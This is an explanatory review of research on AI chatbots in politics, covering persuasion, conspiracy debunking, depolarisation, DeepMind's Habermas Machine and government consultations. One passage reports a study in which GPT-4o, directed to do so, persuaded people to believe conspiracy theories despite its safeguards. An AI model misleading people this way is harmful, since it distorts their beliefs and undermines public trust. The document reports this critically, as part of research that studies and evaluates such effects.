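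A firm that advises campaigns commissioned the study. It measured what chatbots said and cited, so it doesn't show that any voter changed their mind. Some of its advice, such as publishing detailed policy pages, would improve public debate because voters can use those pages too. But it also found that models reproduce a message more coherently when a party repeats it consistently in its campaign material, official records and the press. Repetition doesn't make a message true, and chatbots may give less detailed answers about candidates who can't afford to publish as much.

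### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Tadepalli argues that AI persuades people in studies but not in the world, and that the midterms are the best evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the ads had worked, Tadepalli writes, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans.

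This is good evidence that AI advertising didn't decide the election, but not much evidence about the effects of conversation. Advertisements made with AI are still broadcast persuasion, and the experiments described earlier give no reason to expect large effects from that. Republicans might also have lost by more without AI advertising. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, including who answers the phone and who turns out to vote. An effect the size of the one in the texting example above, 150 votes per million people (0.015%), would be completely hidden by a polling error that large.

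The low response to AI texts is stronger evidence for Tadepalli's explanation that persuaders outside a study struggle to get people to listen. The estimate of votes gained also supports it, since reach limits that number more than any other factor.

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is weaker. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. But that report dates from 2024, when models were much less capable, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught.

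The gap between the experimental and national results may also be smaller than Tadepalli suggests. The article describes the effects in Lin and colleagues' election experiments as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, but a single chatbot in the American experiment did little better than an advertisement. If the effect was modest even among people who were paid to listen, it is not surprising that it doesn't appear in national results.

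*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. Linch thinks that AI probably doesn't yet persuade better than professionals outside the lab, and that people understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

### An experiment that could settle it

A field experiment could replace much of this guesswork, but only if researchers randomised at the right point. For a yes-or-no outcome that is close to evenly split, a common rule of thumb gives the sample needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect:

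people in each group ≈ 4 ÷ (effect)²

If researchers randomly chose whom to text, they would have to detect the 0.015% effect above, which would require about 178 million people in each group, more than the United States could supply. If they instead waited until people replied and then randomly gave them either the persuasive chatbot or one that only explained how to vote, the effect would be 3 percentage points and each group would need about 4,400 people. Kalla and Broockman's placebo canvassing used the same idea.

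The Wisconsin campaign had just enough replies for this, provided that nearly everyone who replied also answered a survey straight after the chat. In practice, several campaigns would need to pool their results. Convos was aiming for more than 100 clients in 2026, so it could probably organise such a trial. But vendors told NPR that their clients don't like to publicise their use of AI, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters would react.

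Studying voting advice is harder for outsiders, because the AI companies hold the conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each analyse about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes they were the first outside researchers to publish independent studies of an AI company's usage data. In its own review of the midterms, Anthropic counted what people asked. To learn whether the answers changed votes, researchers would also have to survey people before and after they asked, and compare them with similar voters who got their information elsewhere.

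## Chatbots that correct, question or coach

Campaigns built their texting chatbots to win votes, but researchers have built others to improve how people think about public questions. Some correct false beliefs, some ask people for their reasons, and others help two opponents talk to each other. Correction is the easiest to evaluate, because a factual belief can be right or wrong in a way that support for a policy can't.

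### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a statement. The person rated their belief in the statement, exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, and rated it again. The model argued against the theory with some people and discussed a neutral topic with the control group.

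The debunking conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024). By comparison, the effect of Chen and colleagues' immigration chatbot shrank by almost half in five weeks.

In one of the most successful conversations, a person who thought aliens had visited a Miami shopping mall asked why so many police had turned up. The chatbot replied that police often respond in force to reports from crowded places, and that an unknown figure in a photograph might have been someone they briefly detained. The person's belief fell from 78 to 12 out of 100. The chatbot's explanations were sensible, but most were guesses, with no evidence from the day.

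### Why the corrections work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether people might change their minds because they defer to a machine they consider neutral, or because it is polite. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the chat to others as a debate. In other versions, they told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them, or to write replies about half as long. The chatbot reduced belief in all these versions. The reduction shrank substantially only when they told it not to use facts or arguments.

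As in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, that instruction banned both reasoning and evidence, so the results can't show which mattered more. The researchers also designed the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a drop of a fifth.

The second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's own reasons, and this worked too. A general fact sheet seems to work less well. Theories that are only a few days old are hard to debunk, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested debunking conversations after two events. Some Democrats thought the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points out of 100 compared with a chat about an irrelevant topic,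 and by 5.6 points compared with a fixed list of information. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, the reductions were 7.5 and 6.5 points.

These results suggest that answering a person's own reasons matters, whether or not it happens in a conversation. Believers in the same conspiracy theory may rely on quite different evidence, and rebutting the wrong evidence gives them no reason to reconsider. That may be why a tailored answer seems to matter here, even though the British study found that personal details added little to political persuasion. Costello and colleagues think people could do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people know enough about every theory they might encounter to do that.

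The method has also worked on older and more hateful conspiracy theories. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either talk to a debunking chatbot or take part in one of two control conditions. The chatbot substantially reduced belief.

By November 2026, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg had begun the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of such trials that covers how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Most of the evidence is still narrow, because research on using AI against false beliefs has relied mainly on randomised trials that measure short-term changes in attitude (Wardle, 2026).

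### Election rumours in 2024

A correction can also come before the rumour, an approach called prebunking. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o wrote material rebutting rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot and the rest read an article. In each format, a control group got material on a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles promoting the rumours.

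| Effect on a scale from 0 to 10 | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours the material addressed | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the other rumours | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |

The effects are small, but about 60% of the first effect remained when the researchers surveyed people again in mid-November. Oddly, the material worked better against rumours it never mentioned. Participants had just read articles arguing for the rumours it did address, which may have weakened its effect on those.

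Confidence in the count depended much more on who won than on the prebunking. After Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to other voters', six times the effect of the prebunking.

Linegar and colleagues report that the article reduced belief in rumours about as much as the chatbot did. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because only 624 people were assigned to the article format, including its control group. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.17 points for the difference between the formats, so the trial could have missed a difference of 0.3 points, which is as large as the entire effect. Still, an article costs less and is easier to check before anyone reads it, so an election office would need a good reason to choose the chatbot.

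### Making false beliefs stronger

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared chatbots that argued for and against conspiracy theories, and found that those arguing against them were not consistently more persuasive. People rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies more highly than the one that debunked them, and it did more to increase their trust in AI. The standard version of GPT-4o produced much the same results as a version without its usual safeguards, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from persuading people to believe conspiracies.

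A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. In the British persuasion experiments, by contrast, false claims seemed to add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. This may be because a chatbot can find true facts in favour of most policies but few that support a false theory. If so, an accuracy instruction would protect people better from conspiracy theories than from one-sided arguments about tax or immigration. The instruction also offers no protection if the person running the chatbot removes it.

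Chatbots look less worrying in ordinary use, when nobody has instructed them to mislead. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that, in British trials with 2,858 people, those who researched political topics with a chatbot learned as much as those who searched the internet.

### Asking people for their reasons

Correction is of limited use in disputes about values, where neither side is simply wrong. A chatbot can instead ask Socratic questions that let people find the weak points in their own views. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested this in two experiments with 5,000 Americans on deliberation.io, a research platform that public officials have also used.

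The AI asked people to set out the arguments supporting their position. For example, a resident might write that closing the high street to cars would ruin the shops. The AI might ask how he thinks most customers get there, and what would have to happen for the shops to lose money. He may find that he doesn't know the answer and has only been assuming one.

The first experiment compared the AI's Socratic questions with three other activities: writing down reflections without the questions, getting AI help in managing emotions, and having an AI correct grammar. The grammar condition is a useful control because people in it also wrote about politics with AI help but weren't prompted to think further. Compared with all three, the Socratic questions moderated extreme views on restricting guns on mental-health grounds.

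The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, and compared the questions with just one alternative, grammar correction. People with extreme views became more moderate, most of all on abortion, where the parties had agreed most at the start. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Their views on issues they had not discussed hardly changed, and only some of the effects lasted a month.

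People did not make better arguments after the questions, but they considered other perspectives more, which is one aim of deliberation. But the changes were concentrated among people who had been unsure of their views, took cues from political leaders, or seldom talked to the other party's supporters. Some of them may have been thinking about the other side for the first time, while others may just have been easily swayed, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two.

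### Chatbots that pull people towards the middle

Unlike the Socratic chatbot, the one Walter (2025) built in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* argued for a particular position, the midpoint of a scale. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much support the United States should give Ukraine, from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win), with 4 meaning support should stay at its current level. Walter excluded people who already chose 4. GPT-4o then had six minutes to try to move each of the others towards 4 by arguing against their side.

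Compared with a control chatbot, this reduced the average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points, although most people didn't move at all. The effect was still detectable a month later, in a survey that Walter had disguised as an unrelated study. The control chatbot was not quite neutral, because Walter had told it to make people more confident in their existing opinion. This probably had little influence on the result, because the positions of liberals and conservatives in the control group did not move apart.

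A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and a page of text. All three groups moved towards the middle, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The text, which listed arguments for both sides much like the briefing in a deliberative poll, had the largest estimated effect and cost almost nothing to deliver. But there was no untreated group, and some people would have drifted towards the middle just by answering the question twice, so the experiment can't show how much any of the three methods achieved.

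People enjoyed the chatbot more than the text or the human persuaders. Learning something new predicted whether they changed their minds, but enjoyment did not. Chatbots that made more arguments persuaded people less, the opposite of what studies of information density have found. Both results are correlations, and a chatbot may have made more arguments because the person was stubborn.

### Firm and accepting opponents

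In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel asked whether a chatbot's manner matters when it disagrees with someone. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, participants discussed whichever of four issues they held the most extreme view on, except for a control group, which talked about firefighters. One chatbot argued firmly and directly against the participant's view. Another also made counterarguments, but it acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions.

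Both chatbots made people's positions less extreme by almost the same amount, 0.28 SD for the firm one and 0.27 SD for the accepting one. But people who talked to the accepting chatbot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.55 SD compared with the firm chatbot's group and 0.23 SD compared with the control group. The firm chatbot therefore seems to have left people colder towards their opponents than the control group's chat about firefighters did.

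The accepting chatbot also left people more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them and to admit that they might be wrong. All these results come from surveys taken immediately after the chat, so nobody knows whether the effects last.

### Whether moderation means better deliberation

These studies count movement towards the middle as a success, but the middle depends on how researchers word the question. In the question about Ukraine, the middle was the current level of support. If the government had doubled its aid the month before, the same chatbot would have argued for twice as much, even though the reasons for and against aid had not changed. Walter acknowledges that people stop agreeing about depolarisation once someone picks a particular position, but defends the midpoint as a natural, neutral reference point.

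Good reasons don't always make people more moderate either. At the Dallas deliberative poll, Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees, and they opposed it more strongly after a weekend of hearing and discussing both sides. If success were measured by moderation, this would count as a failure. Hruschka and Appel add that when a minority is demanding equal rights, persuading people to meet its opponents halfway is not a worthwhile goal. They chose issues such as the budget deficit and energy policy partly to avoid this problem.

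Still, moderation has some merit. Many people hold extreme views with more confidence than their knowledge justifies, and someone who learns that the other side has a point may reasonably become less sure. The Socratic experiments offer some evidence of this, because people also considered other perspectives more. The midpoint chatbot offers much weaker evidence, because Walter told it where people should end up. It would have pushed two residents towards a compromise on the high street even if a reliable survey had just shown that one of them was right about the shops.

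Researchers could test this more fairly by asking people, before and after the chat, for the best argument against their own position and checking what they know about the issue. Someone who does better on both after the chat has deliberated, whether their rating rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Coaching two people who disagree

In all these studies, people talk with the AI itself. AI can also help two people talk to each other, and an early experiment tested this without trying to change anyone's opinion. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) recruited 1,574 people and paired each of them for an online chat with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In about two thirds of the chats, one of the two people got help from GPT-3, a model released before ChatGPT.

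At every other turn, GPT-3 offered this person three ways to rephrase the message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. They could send one of these, edit it, or keep the original. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, which changed the tone of their messages but not the subject.

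Partners of people who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect opponents and let them make their case. In chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Views on gun policy changed no more than in chats without the AI. When the researchers contacted people again almost three months later, they found no remaining effect.

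By the tests of good deliberation, this is a modest improvement in how people treated each other, and it left them free to decide what they thought about guns. But partners who felt understood were partly responding to sentences GPT-3 wrote. If writers send a sympathetic restatement because it takes only one click, their partners may overestimate how carefully the writers had listened.

Coaching would be more valuable if people learned to use the skills without help. Braver Angels, an American citizens' group that tries to reduce political hostility, offers its members an online "Depolarization Dōjō" for this purpose, as Walter describes. They rehearse difficult conversations with AI characters and get advice as they go. Hruschka and Appel give one reason to doubt how far such practice carries over to other conversations. People who talked to their accepting chatbot became more accepting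 in their messages to it, but when they then replied to another participant's opinion on a different subject, they wrote no more acceptingly than anyone else. They had only one short chat and no instruction in how to listen, though, so regular practice might work better.

More recent work focuses on the course of the discussion rather than the wording of messages. In *Beyond Moderation*, another Stanford working paper, an AI drafts statements that participants might agree on and asks them to vote on these between rounds. It then suggests what to discuss next, so that the group can build on any agreement instead of repeating itself. Participants, especially those who started with the most extreme views, preferred these discussions and their outcomes.

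## The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts group statements

The Habermas Machine, built by the AI company Google DeepMind, drafts group statements without having people talk to each other, unlike an AI that suggests statements between rounds of a discussion. Each member of the group writes an opinion in private, and language models combine the opinions into a statement that the whole group might accept.

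Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. They collected the data between January and August 2023 using versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, so the results describe a system now several generations old. They named the system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who studied how free and equal people can reach an understanding through argument.

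### From private opinions to a group statement

The groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member first had five minutes to write an opinion, which averaged 65 words and usually included reasons. A language model used all the opinions to draft 16 possible group statements. A second, smaller model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member had written. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to select one statement.

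The machine repeated this to produce several winners, which the members ranked for themselves. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe this as two levels of voting, with a simulated election among 16 drafts followed by a real one among four simulated winners. Each member then wrote a private critique of the statement that won the real vote. The machine used the critiques to draft revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The members knew an algorithm had written the statements.

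DeepMind had trained both models on earlier discussions among 2,473 people. The drafting model learned from statements that participants had rated highly. The predicting model learned from their rankings to give each statement a score for each person, using a standard formula:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a statement scores one point higher than another for some member, the model predicts that the member will prefer it about 73% of the time.

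The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same people, reports that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. Training also mattered, since the old Chinchilla models, which were trained for the task, did better than the larger and newer Gemini 1.5 Pro did with instructions alone.

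### Five residents and three drafts

Suppose the machine has three drafts about the high street. One would close it to cars permanently, another would close it only at weekends, and the third would keep it open but widen the pavements. The model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Bilal | Permanent closure | Weekend closure | Open |
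| Chloe | Weekend closure | Permanent closure | Open |
| Dan and Esther | Open | Weekend closure | Permanent closure |

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. Weekend closure beats permanent closure 3 to 2, with the votes of Chloe, Dan and Esther, and beats the open street by the same margin, with the votes of Anna, Bilal and Chloe. It therefore wins, although it would have come last in a count of first choices.

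Sometimes each draft loses to one of the others. When this happens with three drafts, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest victory. It also prevents identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model may write nearly the same statement several times.

### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

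That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. But people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

According to the study's summary, people perceived the machine's statements as fairer, but the detailed results only partly support this. A separate panel of 155 people found the statements clearer, more informative, less likely to present the writer's own opinion and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

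There is good evidence that members' critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. They might have favoured the revised statement only because it came last, after they had put in more work. So in another experiment, 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked revisions the machine had written with and without those critiques. They preferred the ones that used their critiques.

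### How far the groups converged

Members rated their own position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one split 4 to 1 scores 60.

Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39% in the first main experiment. In surveys after each question, people said 60% of the time that their view had not changed and 30% of the time that it had moved closer to the group's.

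Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not rise. They couldn't reply to one another and had no critique stage, so this was not a comparison with "unmediated discussions", as *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, describes it. The experiment shows that the group statements increased agreement more than exposure to other opinions did, but it did not test whether five people talking for the same 15 minutes would have converged as much.

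The convergence may come from having any mediator, human or AI, collect private opinions and propose a shared text. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar movement in discussions where participants had preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

The final survey came at the end of the session, so nobody knows how long the agreement lasted. Participants in the Dallas deliberative poll spent a whole weekend on the issues, yet the changes in their policy views had mostly faded after ten months.

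### What happened to minority views

About three quarters of the discussions in the main experiments began with members on both sides of the question. The majority grew in 29–32% of these and the minority in 20–26%, so opinion moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also estimated whose views the statements contained. They used a language model to place each opinion and each statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree", and then calculated the weight w that the minority received:

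statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29% of these groups on average, and their weight, w, was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale with the minority at 0 and the majority at 100, the statement would move from 71 to 64 after the critiques. Dissenters therefore had slightly more influence on the revised statements than their numbers alone would give them. But this method measures only which side a text leans towards, so a statement could move towards the minority without including any of its reasons.

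Chooi and colleagues object that fairness on average does not protect a particular group, because the Schulze method lets a bare majority win. Suppose Chloe changes her ranking to put permanent closure first and weekend closure second. Permanent closure then beats both other drafts by 3 to 2, although Dan and Esther like it least and everyone could have accepted weekend closure.

They propose a rule called the proportional veto core, which gives every subgroup of members a veto in proportion to its size. A subgroup that makes up a share s of the whole group can block a draft if its members all prefer more than 1 − s of the drafts to it. Dan and Esther are 40% of the residents, so they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They prefer two of the three (67%) to permanent closure, so they can block it. Anna, Bilal and Chloe can block the open street in the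 same way, which leaves weekend closure.

This seems a better rule for a system that claims to find common ground. But Chooi and colleagues tested it on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for invented people, so it still needs a trial with real groups. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes an approach that applies fairness rules while the model is writing a statement, instead of choosing among finished drafts.

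### From five people to a thousand

A person can mediate among five people but would struggle to combine a thousand opinions. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. It would write 111 statements in all, and residents could check the one from their own table.

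The voting rule would matter even more here. If 40% of the residents opposed closing the high street and were spread evenly among the tables, each table would have four opponents. If the majority's draft won at every table, all 100 statements would favour closure, and the later rounds would have no disagreement to reconcile.

Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine designed to win approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and that it would be hard to verify that a summary of 1,000 opinions contained nothing invented. The published experiments used groups of no more than five people.

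### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a website that pays people to take part in studies. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic background. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and used the machine to discuss nine questions.

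Group agreement rose by about as much as before. On five questions, the participants as a whole also moved in one direction:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

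Only the first two shifts are statistically strong. The other three narrowly pass the usual 5% threshold. Even if views had not changed on any of the nine questions, there would be a 37% chance of at least one passing it (1 − 0.95⁹, treating the questions as independent). Views on Brexit did not shift.

The event was called an assembly, but it lasted three hours and had no expert witnesses or briefing papers, while Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion alone. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if five people share a false belief, their group statement may repeat it. The event also had no control group, so some of the shifts in participants' views could have come from thinking about the questions for an hour.

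### Whether the model adds a slant

All the shifts in the table, except the one on national pride, are towards positions more common on the left. Good arguments could have caused this, as the organisers of deliberative polls believe about similar shifts, or the model might have tilted the statements. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards agreement, and found no significant relationship.

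This is only mildly reassuring. The estimate was positive (0.11, standard error 0.07), so a moderate influence remains possible. A slant that affected every group equally would also be hard to detect by comparing groups.

Errors in the predicted rankings are another possible source of bias. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers members' preferences instead of asking for them. The simulated election gives every member one vote, but that does little for a member whose vote the model predicts wrongly. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves less clearly. They suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

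People may also approve of a statement because they assume a machine is objective. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that trust in the system might come from misunderstanding its designers' choices, such as how to rank the statements. Researchers could test whether assuming objectivity raises approval by telling half the participants that a person had written the same text.

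By contrast, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A public consultation that used the machine might therefore attract people who trust it and lose those most likely to notice its faults.

### People who never speak to each other

The political theorist Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine's process is not deliberation because participants never defend their views to one another. They only write two short texts and evaluate what the machine produces. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related argument that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

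In reply, Tessler and colleagues say that people may be more honest in private, when nobody can judge them, and that a confident speaker can't dominate a group that never meets. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. The researchers accept that the procedure does little to build trust and empathy, but consider it an open question whether people need these to produce a good proposal or to stand by it later.

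Their defence works best for subjects on which people are afraid to speak. But Esther, who owns a shop, can't ask Anna why she thinks customers will come on foot, so Anna doesn't have to explain. Esther can object to the statement in the critique stage, but her objection goes only to the model, and the others see whatever part of her reasoning the model includes in its revision.

AI can also prepare people for a conversation instead of replacing it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups of people talked to each other, some after an AI had helped them reflect on their views. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group fell by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection and by 0.37 in the control condition. The AI did not change the overall direction in which opinions moved.

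Adding an AI to the conversation itself seems to do less. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in group chats where people decided how to divide money among charities. Average ratings of feeling heard were 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two kinds of AI facilitator, and satisfaction was 4.5 in all three cases.

### Approval, reasons and hidden conflict

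The machine is designed to find a statement that people will approve of, but approval is weak evidence that the reasons behind a statement are good. Everyone on the high street might endorse "We value both thriving shops and clean air", but that would not settle anything. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from the published criticism that endorsement is not enough and people must also be able to trace and challenge how a statement represents them.

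Palomo Hernández goes further and argues that the machine has to produce an agreement to count as working, so it can't end by showing that two positions are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground needn't mean consensus. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people can accept it as fair without sharing every view in it. They describe the output as a non-binding proposal that people may reject.

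The results partly support them. Ratings from the first main experiment showed that most groups were still not unanimous after using the machine. But the machine was trained to write statements that people would endorse, and they may endorse a vague account of shared values more readily than a blunt account of a dispute. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing the ratings beside the statement and by letting members vote that no draft is acceptable.

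Conflict between organised interests is harder to handle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to assume away competition between factions for power. If the council were going to act on the statement, a shopkeepers' association might tell its members to exaggerate their opposition. The machine relies on people writing sincerely. Participants in the experiments had little reason to lie, and Tessler and colleagues say they don't know how the machine would perform with real political stakes.

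### Losing practice at argument

Palomo Hernández also worries that people who leave mediation to a machine will have less need for their own skills in arguing and giving reasons. None of the experiments measured this, and an hour with the machine is too short to weaken anyone's abilities. Regular use might have some effect, particularly if it replaced meetings where people now practise these skills.

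Tessler and colleagues don't address this worry directly, but they suggest that AI could coach people to express their views, or write drafts for a human mediator to edit. Either approach would leave people more to do. They also concede that one-to-one coaching brings a greater risk of manipulation.

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that systems like the Habermas Machine save the mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate for people, who can correct their representatives.

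*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such substitutes. In the study, AI agents were given the beliefs that people had brought to a group puzzle, and they reached full consensus far more often than the people had. Part of the gap arose because some people had not taken part in the discussion, but a substantial difference remained in groups where everyone had. The study covered a single puzzle with a correct answer. A false consensus would be harder to spot on a political question, where there is no correct answer to check against.

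### Habermas's own standard

The researchers chose the name because, in their words, Habermas proposed that "when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions, agreement will emerge". Palomo Hernández says this misreads Habermas, who called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. For Habermas, people in a discussion have to be open to agreement, even if they never reach it. Otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), also questions the nature of AI-generated agreement.

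As Palomo Hernández explains it, Habermas's standard concerns the procedure of discussion. It requires that people exchange competing arguments without coercion, treat any result as possibly wrong and open to further dispute, and be able to challenge anything, including the rules.

The Habermas Machine does well on freedom from pressure. Its results can also stay open to dispute if organisers treat them as proposals. Participants had no say over the rules or the agenda. An AI generated the questions from 175 examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández accepts that the machine doesn't require this, because a group could choose its own questions.

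In its present form, the machine can't supply an exchange of arguments. Its models predict which text people will approve of, whereas Habermas wanted people to test each other's reasons. The researchers' technical term, "caucus mediator", describes the machine better than its name does. A caucus mediator meets each side of a dispute privately and then proposes terms that all of them might accept.

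## Governments that have used AI in public consultation

Governments have used AI systems in consultations about real decisions, unlike the researchers who tested the Habermas Machine. Some of these systems take part in the discussion by running the meeting or asking people for their views, so they could change what people think. Others only sort people's comments for officials, and can change only what those officials believe citizens think.

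| Consultation | What the AI did | How people joined | How many took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, false information online, 2024 | Moderated small-group discussions | Text messages to random phone numbers | 447 people |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 25-year plan, 2025 | Sorted residents' ideas and summarised the votes on them | Open website | Nearly 8,000 people |
| California, recovery from the Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Found themes in comments and helped draft policy options | Volunteers affected by the fires | 1,289 comments, then about 209 votes per option |
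| California, government efficiency, 2025 | Sorted comments | Volunteers among state employees | 1,469 people |
| California, AI policy, 2026 | Sorted comments | Open to all residents | Over 2,700 people |

### Taiwan's assembly on false information

In March 2024 Taiwan's government held an online deliberative poll on what large internet platforms should do about deepfakes and other false content. The poll used the Stanford platform and its automated moderator. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes the rule for AI as "AI only facilitates". Participants met in groups of about ten and put questions to eight experts.

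The organisers used 111, the Taiwanese government's official messaging number, to text 200,000 random phone numbers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* that 1,760 valid replies came back, or 0.9%. About the same share answered the campaign chatbot's texts in Wisconsin. The organisers chose people from those who replied to match the population by age, gender and region, and 447 attended.

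Among the participants, 88% had a college education or more. About 93% used a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54%. Part of the imbalance was deliberate, because the organisers also recruited about 50 people from the digital industry. Tang calls this group "statistically the same as the wider polity", but that may be roughly true only of the traits the organisers balanced.

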